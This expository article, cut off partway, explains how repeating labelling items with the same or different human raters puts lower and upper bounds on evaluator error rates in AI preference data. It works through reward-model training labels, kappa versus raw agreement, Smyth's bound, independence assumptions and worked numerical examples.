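# Test–retest and intra-rater consistency as bounds on human evaluator error

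## What repeating an item can measure

Test–retest consistency is the extent to which a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It is also called intra-rater or intra-annotator consistency. In AI development, the measure applies to human evaluators, whose judgments developers use to train and compare language models. Much of this judging is done without an answer key, so nobody can count the evaluators' mistakes directly. Repeating questions is a partial substitute. If a question has one right answer and a person gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

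### A label with no answer key

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store facts about their users, researchers paid people to compare pairs of responses. Each participant saw one of their own earlier ChatGPT queries with two responses side by side. A language model had written one using notes about the participant's life and the other without them. The participant then said which response they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

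The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a program that gives each response a score meant to track how much people would like it. The standard method converts the difference between the scores of two responses, R(a) − R(b), into a probability that a person prefers a. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as a's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then tune a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Some projects collect quality labels instead of comparisons, and the rater grades a single response, for example from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100.

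Developers also use such labels for evaluation, by counting how often people prefer one system's output to another's. Under ordinary instructions, participants in the memory study preferred the response with personal notes in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%. The study's reward model picked the same response as the participant 72.8% of the time. Wrong labels in the training data train the reward model on false preferences, and wrong labels in the test data cause some of its correct predictions to be counted as errors.

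A single label does not show whether the evaluator made a mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that a preference label records only that the evaluator preferred one response to another. The two may differ subtly or both be partly flawed, and the label does not record the reason for the choice. There is also no answer key for which of two chatbot answers a given person would prefer. The memory study is an extreme case, since each participant judged responses about their own life and no one else could judge in their place.

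The difficulty of measuring accuracy predates chatbots. In a guide to agreement between coders for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, Krippendorff defines accuracy as correspondence with a trusted standard and adds that such standards are rarely available. When one exists, there is little reason to pay people to label the material again.

### The terms

An *item* is one thing to be judged, such as a single response or a pair of responses. A *rater* is a person who labels items, called an "annotator" or "evaluator" in many papers. *Ground truth* is the right label for an item, established independently of the raters under study. The *error rate*, ε, is the share of labels that differ from the right label, averaged over items and the occasions on which raters see them. Without ground truth, ε still has a value, but nobody can compute it.

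A *retest* shows a rater the same items again, with the first answers hidden. In the memory study, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 stored pairs a second time. If we ignore changes in how strongly they preferred a response, they preferred the same one as before on 51 pairs and did not on the other 24. The *self-disagreement rate*, d, is the share of repeated items to which one rater gives two different labels. Pooled over the ten participants, it is 24 out of 75, or 32%.

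*Between-rater disagreement* is the share of items on which two different raters give different labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on average 71.4% of the time, so between-rater disagreement was 28.6%. The tasks, raters and label options all differ from those behind the 32% figure, so comparing the two doesn't show that people agree with others better than with themselves.

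A measurement is *reliable* if it repeats and *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Artstein (2012) gives the example of a mercury thermometer, which may give more repeatable readings than a rival instrument and still be badly calibrated. Similarly, raters who faithfully apply a bad guideline will agree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) therefore advises researchers to report evidence of validity alongside any agreement score.

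### What a changed answer proves

Repeating an item can reveal error but cannot rule it out. If a rater gives the item two different labels, at least one must be wrong, but matching labels may both be wrong too.

When a rater labels an item twice and only one of two possible labels is right, the rater may be right both times, wrong both times, or right once and wrong once. Only the last case produces a disagreement, so matching labels don't show whether the rater was right or wrong. The number of disagreements is therefore a lower bound on the number of mistakes, but not an upper bound. With three or more possible labels, the lower bound still holds but may be further below the true number, since two different labels can both be wrong.

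In the memory study, the retest produced 150 labels on 75 pairs, and 24 pairs received conflicting labels. If each participant had a single true preference about each pair that lasted through the three days, at least 24 of the 150 labels were wrong. The other 51 pairs may also contain mistakes, possibly many, but they don't raise this minimum.

Inconsistent answers set a floor on evaluator error only if the question has the same correct answer both times. Someone who has changed their mind, or who never had a preference to report, can answer differently on two days without misreporting anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common for the value-laden questions that matter most in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, holds that text interpretation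 has no ground truth that could settle what is accurate. The assumption of a fixed correct answer is easier to accept for "which summary contains a factual error?" than for "which answer do you like better?"

The same reasoning applies to different raters. In the study of research reports, the three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. On each of the remaining 42.2%, at least one expert chose wrongly if one report really was better.

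Researchers dispute how much disagreement between labels matters for a finished dataset. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, calls reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct annotations. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, deny that standard agreement measures are necessary for a high-quality corpus, and they compare the usual checks on trained annotators with a probabilistic model of crowdsourced labels. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Artstein grants that labels from several unreliable annotators can hold enough information for a model to infer the right ones. When two labels conflict, the collected labels contain a mistake, but a good method of combining them may still recover the right answer. A project that collects only one label per item, as many do to save money, cannot use such a method.

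### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. Researchers call it percent agreement, raw agreement or observed agreement, and its complement is raw disagreement. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein describes a task in which annotators search more than 19,000 words for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with no word in common, would agree on about 98% of the words.

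Kappa corrects for this. Write P<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected if both raters handed out labels at random, each at their usual frequencies. Then

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

Cohen's kappa, for two raters, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. Fleiss's kappa handles more raters and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, so the two statistics can differ on the same data.

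Kappa and raw agreement can differ widely on real data. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, had two annotators judge whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. The first annotator rejected three situations, and the second rejected six others. The right-hand column below is an invented comparison with the same nine disagreements but an even spread of labels.

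| | *PairPref* | Invented, even labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 391 | 196 |
| Only the first annotator accepts | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second annotator accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Both reject | 0 | 195 |
| Raw agreement | 97.75% | 97.75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 97.77% | 50.00% |
| Kappa | −0.010 | 0.955 |

In the *PairPref* column, chance agreement is 97.77%, which is the product of the two acceptance rates (99.25% and 98.5%) plus the very small product of the two rejection rates. The annotators agreed slightly less often than that, so kappa is negative. In the invented column, chance accounts for only half the agreement, and kappa is close to perfect.

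Bounds on error need raw disagreement, which kappa alone does not give. In both columns, nine situations carry conflicting labels, so at least nine of the 800 labels are wrong, although kappa is −0.010 in one column and 0.955 in the other. Calculating the nine from kappa also requires knowing how often each annotator used each label. The minimum needs no correction for chance agreement, because labels that match by luck add nothing to it and any two that conflict include a mistake, whatever caused the conflict.

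Kappa instead measures whether raters can tell the rare cases from the common ones. The raters in the *PairPref* column show no sign of doing so, since they never rejected the same situation, and a low error rate would be of little use to someone who wanted to find those rare cases. Both figures are worth reporting. In the study of research reports, the raw agreement of 71.4% corresponds to a Fleiss's kappa of 0.428, which is "moderate" by a common convention. A reader given only that word would probably not guess that the experts split on more than four pairs in ten. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had raters relabel items after two weeks and report a raw self-agreement of 74.2% and a mean kappa of 0.23.

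### How rarely anyone checks

Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology frequently report how well a rater repeats their own measurements, according to Abercrombie and colleagues, who also cite examples from economics, software engineering and psychology. To see whether language researchers do the same, they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, on 14 September 2022. The search returned 138 publications. They removed duplicates and papers that did not have the same person annotate items again, which left 56 from an archive of more than 80,000.

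More than half of the 56 papers concern machine translation, mostly human judgments of translation quality. This count overstates how widely the practice of repeating items has spread, because eleven of the 56 are findings papers from one annual series of translation workshops and conferences. The papers outside machine translation cover text generation, semantics, syntax, emotion detection and the automatic grading of texts, with one on abusive language. Where authors gave a reason for repeating items, it was usually quality control.

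The proportion, about 0.07%, understates how common retests are among studies that could have run one, because many papers in the archive involve no human labelling, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge. The search is also four years old and covers one archive, while much of the work on preference data appears elsewhere. Retests seem to be rare in that work too. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two less common datasets for their analysis because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack repeated items, and the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

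The standard advice may be part of the explanation. Artstein tells researchers to compare different annotators because a single person might remember their earlier labels. Krippendorff also prefers agreement between coders, which he regards as stronger evidence than one coder's stability. A project that follows this advice can report a respectable agreement score without asking anyone the same question twice.

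Some recent studies have annotators rate the same item more than once, including *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). In the latter, annotators rated the similarity of response pairs and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. The paper reports high stability. The study also mixed in pairs of identical responses, a rare kind of item for which the right answer is known in advance.

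Repeating a label uses money that could have bought a new one, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating a small subset of items already gives some signal. In the memory study, 75 of the 1,047 judgments (about 7%) were repeats.

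## From self-disagreement to a minimum error rate

At least 24 of the 150 labels in the memory study's retest were wrong, which is 16%, or half the self-disagreement rate of 32%. The same calculation works for any rater who labels every item twice. It needs no assumption about how the rater makes mistakes, but it gives a weak minimum and a nearly useless upper limit. Extra assumptions narrow the range, but the result then depends on those assumptions being true.

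### Half the self-disagreement rate

Suppose a rater labels n items twice and each item has one right label throughout. The two labels conflict on dn items, so at least dn of the 2n labels are wrong, and dividing by 2n gives

ε ≥ d/2.

The argument holds whether or not the rater was tired, remembered the first answers or found some items harder than others.

In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016) use a more general form of this bound, which they credit to Smyth. Their items are the pixels of an image, and annotators mark those that show a feature such as a landslide or a blood vessel. For each pixel, they count the labels in the minority. The minimum error rate is the sum of these counts divided by the total number of labels. With two labels per item, the minority has one label when the answers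 conflict and none when they match, so the formula reduces to d/2.

Smyth suggested that a minimum error rate of up to 10% is acceptable in experimental data, which corresponds to a self-disagreement rate of 20%. The memory study's labels would exceed that limit, as would those from the raters Abercrombie and colleagues retested after two weeks. Those raters' self-agreement of 74.2% implies an error rate of at least 12.9% if every item had one right label.

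When only two labels are possible, the missing part of the error rate is easy to name. Let b be the share of items that the rater gets wrong both times. A conflict contains exactly one mistake and a double error contains two, so

ε = d/2 + b.

*Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) proves an equivalent identity, but for comparing a system's output with reference labels that may be wrong. In a retest, we can observe d but not b. We know only that b cannot exceed 1 − d, the share of items with matching labels. With d = 0.32, the error rate could be anywhere from 16% (if every matching pair of labels is right) to 84% (if every matching pair is wrong).

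### When the two answers are independent

To narrow the range, we need an assumption about how often a rater repeats a mistake. The simplest assumption is that each answer depends partly on chance. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of why people disagree about toxic online comments, notes that a rater who sees the same borderline comment repeatedly may not label it the same way each time. We can therefore describe how one rater labels one comment by the probability of each label.

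Suppose the rater has the same probability e<sub>i</sub> of mislabeling item i at both presentations, and the first answer does not influence the second. With two possible labels, the answers conflict if exactly one is wrong. This can happen in two orders, each with probability e<sub>i</sub>(1 − e<sub>i</sub>), so the rater contradicts themselves on item i with probability 2e<sub>i</sub>(1 − e<sub>i</sub>).

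Psychologists who study choices between gambles use the same formula. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes models in which a person truly prefers one option and reports the other with probability e. One invented example in the paper has 100 pairs of responses to a repeated choice between A and B. The response was A both times in 30 pairs and B both times in 50, and it changed in the other 20, 10 times in each direction. Setting 2e(1 − e) equal to 0.20 gives an e of about 11%.

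In this example, the errors on the two presentations are independent, but the responses are strongly related because the true preference carries over. B received 60% of the responses each time, so if the responses were unrelated, both would have been B in 36% of pairs. The actual figure was 50%.

Items usually differ in difficulty, so the error chance varies from item to item. Averaging the conflict probability over all items gives

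d = 2ε(1 − ε) − 2V,

where V is the variance of the error chances e<sub>i</sub>. A variance cannot be negative, so d is at most 2ε(1 − ε). Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, takes the same step from individual chances to an average in a proof about automatic classifiers. Solving the inequality for ε gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ ε ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2.

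For a task with two labels and d = 0.32, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so the error rate lies between 20% and 80%. The minimum rises from 16% to 20% because a rater who makes independent errors, with a 20% chance of error on every item, labels 4% of items wrong both times.

If the error chance varies across items, a given d implies an error rate strictly inside the range. Some early true-and-error models assumed one error rate for every choice problem. Birnbaum's version uses repeated presentations to estimate a separate rate for each problem. A single rate would be hard to defend for a retest of language-model outputs, where some comparisons are obvious and others nearly tied. If the error chance varies in this way, the true error rate is above 20% even if the rater is usually right.

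The range is symmetric around 50% because e(1 − e) stays the same when e and 1 − e are swapped. Suppose one rater is wrong on 20% of labels, and a second rater always gives the opposite answer and so is wrong on 80%. Both raters contradict themselves on the same items, so they have the same d.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses the same kind of repeated labels and codes the two possible answers as +1 and −1. In its model, the expected product of an annotator's two answers to a question is m², where m is the annotator's average answer to that question. If +1 is right, m is 0.6 when the chance of error is 20% and −0.6 when it is 80%, but m² is 0.36 in both cases. The labels show which answer an annotator favours on a question, but finding out whether that answer is right requires ground truth.

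### Assuming that the rater is usually right

Few people who pay for labels believe their raters are wrong 80% of the time. If we assume only that the rater is right on more than half of all labels, the error rate must be at least 20% and below 50%.

A stronger assumption, more common in formal models, is that the rater is more often right than wrong on every item. Each e<sub>i</sub> is then below one half, so 1 − e<sub>i</sub> is above one half and 2e<sub>i</sub>(1 − e<sub>i</sub>) is at least e<sub>i</sub>. Averaging over items gives ε ≤ d. For d = 0.32, the error rate then lies between 20% and 32%.

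Two hypothetical raters, both with a d of 32%, mark the ends of this range. The first has a 20% chance of error on every item. The second guesses at random on 64% of items and is always right on the rest. The second rater contradicts themselves on half of the guessed items, which gives the d of 32%, and is wrong on half of the guesses, which gives an error rate of 32%.

The table shows how much each assumption contributes at different levels of self-disagreement, for items with two possible labels.

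| Self-disagreement rate d | Error rate, no further assumption | Error rate if answers are independent | Error rate if the rater is also more often right than wrong on every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5–97.5% | 2.6–97.4% | 2.6–5% |
| 10% | 5–95% | 5.3–94.7% | 5.3–10% |
| 20% | 10–90% | 11.3–88.7% | 11.3–20% |
| 32% | 16–84% | 20–80% | 20–32% |
| 40% | 20–80% | 27.6–72.4% | 27.6–40% |
| 50% | 25–75% | 50% | 50% |

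Independence matters most when raters contradict themselves often. At the extreme, where a rater contradicts themselves on 50% of items, the assumption holds only if they guess on every item. For consistent raters, independence adds almost nothing, and the upper limit comes almost entirely from the assumption in the last column. Without that assumption, a rater who contradicts themselves on only 5% of items could still be wrong on 97% of labels.

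That assumption rules out stable mistakes. If a rater misunderstands a guideline and mislabels an item nearly every time they see it, their chance of error on that item is close to one, which the assumption doesn't allow. Suppose a third rater guesses on 64% of items, is always right on 26% and always wrong on the remaining 10%. Their self-disagreement rate is again 32%, but their error rate is 42%, well above the supposed maximum. Retesting doesn't reveal the additional errors because the items they always get wrong produce no conflicts.

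Researchers often build the assumption into a model by limiting a parameter. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) describes annotators who flip the true label with a probability between 0 and 0.5, and *Individual true and error model* uses the same limits for each choice a person makes. The limit is fairly harmless in research on personal choices, because the "true" preference belongs to the person choosing, and it would be odd to say that someone truly prefers A if they nearly always pick B. But whether a summary contains a factual error does not depend on what the rater tends to answer. For a rater who checks summaries, the limit is therefore a substantive claim about competence, which somebody would have to check against known answers.

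### More than two labels

Many label schemes have more than two options. Participants in the memory study could answer "about the same", which gives the scale three labels even when we ignore strength of preference. With K > 2 labels, a rater can also contradict themselves by giving two different wrong answers, so the same amount of self-disagreement can come from slightly fewer mistakes.

Suppose the rater mislabels an item with probability e. Two independent answers match if both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or if both are the same wrong label. The second kind of match is least likely when the rater spreads mistakes evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels, and its probability is then e²/(K − 1). The chance of a conflict is therefore at most

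e(2 − eK/(K − 1)).

Averaging over items, as before, and solving for the error rate gives

ε ≥ ((K − 1)/K)(1 − √(1 − dK/(K − 1))).

For K = 2, this reduces to the earlier formula. When d = 0.32, the minimum is 18.6% for K = 3 and 18.0% for K = 5. It falls toward 17.5% as K grows, so it stays above the d/2 bound of 16%.

The inequality behind this formula is Cover and Hart's result about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the two cases are nearly identical, so their labels behave like two independent labels of one item. The classifier's error rate then corresponds to d, and the lowest error rate any classifier could reach corresponds to ε if the right label is always the most likely one.

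*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses the K-label formula to estimate how often an eavesdropper must fail when trying to identify web pages from encrypted traffic. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) writes the result in an equivalent form. In the terms of a retest, it is

d ≥ ε ≥ d/(1 + √(1 − dK/(K − 1))).

The denominator lies between 1 and 2, so the minimum always falls between d/2 and d. The left-hand side extends the earlier upper limit to any number of labels. It assumes that the rater gives the right label more often than any other on each item, which again excludes stable mistakes. Without that condition, the upper limit can disappear. For example, with three labels, a rater who chose one wrong label with probability 80% and the other with probability 20% would be wrong every time but have a self-disagreement rate of 32%.

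For the memory study, the three-label formula gives an error rate of at least 18.6% if the participants' answers were independent and their preferences did not change. This minimum has sampling error because it concerns the raters' underlying chances of error, which 75 pairs can estimate only roughly. The d/2 bound has none because it covers only mistakes in the labels that the researchers collected. A 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 23% to 43%, which puts the minimum between 12% and 27%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, since it treats the pairs as unrelated when only ten people judged them.

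### What breaks the bounds

If the right label changes over time, as true preferences do in Birnbaum and Wan's (2020) *MARTER* model, even the d/2 bound no longer holds. If the right label is fixed, violations of independence affect the bounds differently.

Memory is the most obvious violation. A rater who recalls the first answer may repeat it without judging the item again. Suppose a rater has a 20% chance of error on every item and copies half of their first answers from memory. Their self-disagreement rate falls from 32% to 16%, but their error rate stays at 20% because a copied answer is wrong as often as the original.

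An analyst who knows only the 16% would calculate a minimum error rate of 8% from d/2 and 8.8% from the independence formula. Both minimums are correct, though weaker than they would have been without memory. But if the analyst also assumed that the rater was more often right than wrong, they would wrongly conclude that the error rate was at most 16%, when it is in fact 20%. Memory therefore makes a rater look more accurate than they are, and it does the most damage to the upper limit, which is the figure a project would most like to quote.

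Conflicts can also be more frequent than they would be if errors were independent. A rater might deliberately vary their answers, perhaps because they take the second presentation as a hint that the first answer was wrong. If a rater labels everything correctly in the first round and then changes 32% of the answers in the second, their error rate over both rounds is 16%, below the supposed minimum of 20%.

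A changing chance of error has the same effect. If a rater makes no mistakes in one pass while fresh and mislabels 32% of items in the other while tired, the self-disagreement rate is again 32% and the average error rate is 16%. In both cases only the d/2 bound still holds, and it equals the actual error rate because the rater never gets the same item wrong twice.

Some violations are detectable in the data. With two labels, independent answers have an expected self-disagreement rate of at most 50%. If the observed rate is higher, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. In a small retest, this can happen by chance. *Bayes, not Naïve* describes the same problem with noisy measurements and handles it by capping the quantity under the root. In a large retest, a rate well above 50% is evidence against independence.

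Birnbaum cites experiments with Bahra in which some people reversed their preference on all 20 choice problems between one block of trials and another. If the reversals were independent and each had a probability of at most one half, the probability of reversing all 20 would be less than one in a million. Birnbaum concludes that these people more plausibly changed their true preferences. If the problems had fixed right answers, the d/2 bound would still apply, and exactly half of these people's answers across the two blocks would be wrong, because they chose each of the two options once on every problem.

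Another check compares how often labels switch from A to B and from B to A. If the error chances stay constant, the two kinds of switch should be about equally common. One of Birnbaum's invented tables has 25 switches in one direction and 5 in the other, which is enough to reject the model. The check misses changes that affect both labels equally. A tiring rater may start to mistake A for B and B for A at similar rates, so the switches balance even though the chance of error has risen. Balanced switches are therefore weak evidence that the independence bound holds.

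### What further presentations add

Each additional presentation of an item helps to show how stable the rater's answer to it is. If the rater guesses at random between two labels, the chance of seeing conflicting answers is 50% after two presentations, 75% after three and 87.5% after four.

A third presentation adds little information about the overall error rate. If three two-way labels are not unanimous, one differs from the other two, so exactly two of the three possible pairs conflict. The share of items with a split is therefore always 1.5 times the average self-disagreement rate, d. The extra labels do make the estimate of d more precise, and they can reveal a change over time, for example if the first and second rounds conflict far less often than the second and third. But they don't show whether a rater makes occasional slips on all items or guesses on some and is certain on others.

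A fourth presentation can, because the answers can now split either 3–1 or 2–2. The table compares four invented raters whose answers are independent and who all have a self-disagreement rate of 32%.

| Invented rater | Error rate | Split after three presentations | Unanimous after four | Three to one after four | Two to two after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of error on every item | 20% | 48% | 41.1% | 43.5% | 15.4% |
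| 80% chance of error on every item | 80% | 48% | 41.1% | 43.5% | 15.4% |
| Guesses on 64% of items, always right on the rest | 32% | 48% | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Guesses on 64% of items, always wrong on the rest | 68% | 48% | 44% | 32% | 24% |

Raters who guess on some items produce more even splits and fewer three-to-one splits than raters who slip at a constant rate. With enough presentations, an analyst could use this difference to tell that a rater was guessing on 64% of items. Guesses between two labels are wrong half the time whatever the right answers are, so the minimum error rate would rise from 20% to 32% and the maximum would fall from 80% to 68%.

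Within each pair of raters, however, the rows differ only in the error rate. More presentations would never distinguish the two raters, because a rater and their opposite always split their answers in the same proportions.

Psychologists have used long series of repeats to estimate error rates for individual people. In *Dominance and transitivity*, a study of preferences between gambles, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 participants judge each choice problem four times, so he could fit two error rates per problem instead of one. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) presented each problem 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, and estimated error rates for each problem and each person. Even 60 independent answers can estimate a 20% error rate only to within about ten percentage points either way. Getting this much detail about every item in a labelling project would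 use most of the budget on repeats.

Projects can also use repeated labels to correct mistakes, by keeping the answer that the rater gives most often. This helps only where the rater tends to favour the right answer. If a rater has a 20% chance of error on every item, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 10.4% of the time. If the chance of error is 80%, taking the majority raises the error rate to 89.6%.

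More elaborate statistical methods face the same ambiguity. *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, by Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues, studies how geologists identify small volcanoes in radar images, a task in which the same scientist can produce different lists on different occasions. Its basic model assumes that one person labels the same image regions several times and that these labels are independent given each region's true type. An algorithm alternates between estimating the true types and estimating how often the labeller mistakes one type for another.

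The researchers don't know the true types at the start, so they set each region's initial probabilities to the proportions in which the labeller gave it each label. This favours solutions in which the labels are mostly correct. A solution with the types swapped throughout would fit the repeated labels equally well, so the researchers need evidence beyond those labels to reject it.

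## Repeating with the same rater and with a different rater

A retest cannot reveal a mistake that the rater makes every time. A second rater might reveal it, because they may not make the same mistake, and if the two raters' labels conflict, at least one label is wrong.

### A minimum for any number of raters

Suppose N raters label an item and c of them choose the most common label. Whatever the right label is, at most c raters chose it, so at least N − c are wrong. Averaging over all items gives

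ε ≥ 1 − (average share of raters who chose the most common label).

The error rate equals this minimum if the most common label is always right. Padhraic Smyth published the bound in 1996, in *Bounds on the Mean Classification Error Rate of Multiple Experts*. Lampert and colleagues apply its two-label version to pixels. With two raters, the minimum is half the between-rater disagreement, like the d/2 bound for one rater asked twice.

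If three raters split 2–1 on 30% of items and agree on the rest, at least a third of the labels on the split items are wrong, so the average error rate is at least 10%. In the study of research reports, the three experts did not all agree on 42.2% of pairs. If one report in each pair really was better, their average error rate was at least 14.1%.

For larger groups, average disagreement between pairs of raters can understate the minimum error rate. Suppose five raters split 3–2 on every item. Six of the ten pairs conflict, so between-rater disagreement is 60%, and halving it gives 30%. But at least two of the five raters must be wrong on each item, so the minimum is 40%. The pairwise calculation is too low because it counts no error between the two minority raters, who agree with each other but are both wrong if the majority is right. Reporting how many raters chose each label on each item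 therefore gives readers a better minimum than reporting only average agreement.

Adding raters can bring the minimum closer to the true error rate. If every rater has an independent 20% chance of mislabelling each two-label item, the expected minimum is 16% with two or three raters and 18.6% with five, and it approaches 20% as the group grows. As with retests, the figures would be the same if every rater had an 80% chance of error.

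A low minimum error rate may only mean that most items are easy. In one of the datasets that Lampert and colleagues examined, 13 people marked the fissures in an aerial image of a landslide in the French Alps. The minimum average error rate was 1.26%, far below the 10% that Smyth considered acceptable and the 20% minimum in Smyth's own example, the labelling of volcanoes on Venus. The rate was low because most of the image was background that nobody marked. All 13 people agreed on only about 0.7% of the pixels that at least one of them had marked as a fissure.

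The bound is also weaker without the labels for each item. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) lists the verdicts of two human panels on 25 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a benchmark for comparing language models. Each panel could prefer either response or call a tie. The panels disagreed on 11 pairs, so if each pair had one right verdict, at least 11 of the 50 verdicts (22%) were wrong. One panel preferred the first response 4 times and the second 14 times, with 7 ties, and the other's totals were 5, 10 and 10. Four disagreements are the fewest that could produce these totals, so a reader who saw only the totals could prove only that the average error rate was at least 8%.

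Human experts on MT-Bench agree with each other about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel thinks this figure sounds more reassuring than it should, because it implies an average error rate of at least 10%. He proposes that researchers who build an answer key from experts' conflicting labels also report how accurate those experts could have been, given how often they disagreed.

### Working out which rater is wrong

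Smyth's bound applies to the group's average error rate, and individual raters may be much better or worse. Suppose raters A and B always agree, C gives the other of two possible labels on 30% of items, and all three are right whenever they agree. The same labels could arise in two ways. If C is wrong on the disputed items, C has an error rate of 30%, A and B make no mistakes, and the average is 10%. If C is right on them, A and B are each wrong on 30% of items, and the average is 20%.

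A project that ranked its raters by how often they departed from the majority would put C last either way. *ALIVE* (2026), which concerns unreliable data sources rather than people, shows that a source's departure rate can differ from its true error rate by at most w, the share of items on which the majority is wrong. This is because on every other item, departing from the majority is the same as making a mistake. In the example, if C is right, w is 30%, and C's departure rate of 30% overstates C's error rate by the full 30 percentage points. Without ground truth nobody knows w, so dropping the most frequent dissenter could remove the best rater.

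Statistical models can estimate each rater's error rate, but they need assumptions about how the raters' mistakes are related. In the Venus study, Smyth and colleagues had four geologists mark possible volcanoes in four radar images, which produced 269 candidates. The geologists also sorted the candidates into categories by which features of a volcano were visible. To extend their model from one labeller to four, the researchers assumed that the geologists' labels were independent given a region's true category.

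When one geologist put a region in the third category, the model estimated that it most likely belonged in the second. Retesting that geologist alone would not have revealed this apparent habit if it was stable. Comparing the geologist with colleagues could reveal it because they used the categories differently. However, the model inferred the true categories from the same four people's labels, so it could not detect a habit that all four shared.

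### What each kind of repetition detects

The next table shows two invented raters who choose between two labels. Each row describes how they behave on a set of items, and their answers are independent.

| Rater A | Rater B | Average self-disagreement | Between-rater disagreement | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always right | 20% chance of error | 16% | 20% | 10% |
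| Always right | Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always wrong | Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When both raters guess, asking the same rater again reveals as many conflicts as asking a different rater. When one rater is always right and the other is always wrong, only asking a different rater reveals conflicts. Neither method reveals a mistake that both raters always make.

The difference between the two disagreement rates has an exact meaning. For a given item, let p<sub>k</sub> be the probability that A chooses label k, and let q<sub>k</sub> be the same probability for B. Two independent answers from A match with probability Σp<sub>k</sub>², and two from B match with probability Σq<sub>k</sub>². An answer from A matches one from B with probability Σp<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>. So

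average self-disagreement = 1 − ½Σ(p<sub>k</sub>² + q<sub>k</sub>²),

between-rater disagreement = 1 − Σp<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

between-rater disagreement − average self-disagreement = ½Σ(p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)².

The right-hand side is the variance between the two raters' probabilities, summed over the labels. The result also holds for more than two raters if the variance is the sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of raters. For a whole dataset, both sides are averages over items. In the second row of the table, the raters' probabilities differ by 0.2 for each of the two labels, which gives a summed variance of 0.04, equal to the gap of four percentage points between 16% and 20%.

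A variance cannot be negative, so raters should on average disagree with each other at least as often as with themselves. Half the disagreement rate is a lower bound on the average error rate, so this bound should be at least as high when the second label comes from a different rater. A project that can afford one more label per item can therefore usually prove a higher average error rate by paying a different person. But then it can't tell whether its raters hold different views or are each inconsistent.

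The identity assumes that answers are independent, and it can err in either direction when they aren't. Raters who remember their first answers contradict themselves less, which makes the differences between people look larger than they are. If a project revises its guidelines between the two rounds, raters may all change their answers in the same way. They would then contradict their own earlier labels while still agreeing with each other, and the gap could be negative.

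Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein name these sources of variation in their book *Noise*. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments between occasions, which a retest measures. Level noise comes from differences in people's average judgments, as when one rater is stricter than another. Pattern noise comes from differences in how people respond to particular cases, and two raters can show it even if they are equally strict overall. The variance in the identity combines level noise with the part of pattern noise that is stable over time.

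Suppose two perfectly stable raters flag offensive comments. If one flags 40% of the comments and the other flags only half of those, they disagree on 20% of the comments, and their totals show that one is stricter. If each flags 30% and two thirds of the comments each flags are the same, they also disagree on 20%, but their totals are identical, so only a comment-by-comment comparison would show the disagreement. In both cases, retesting each rater would find no inconsistency, although at least 10% of their combined labels are wrong if each comment has one right label.

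### Retesting 16 people on four tasks

Comparing the two kinds of disagreement requires several raters who each label the same items twice. Abercrombie and colleagues ran such a study with workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. The workers lived in the United States, spoke English as their first language and had a 100% approval rate. Thirty people started the first task, and the results come from the 16 who completed both rounds of all four tasks.

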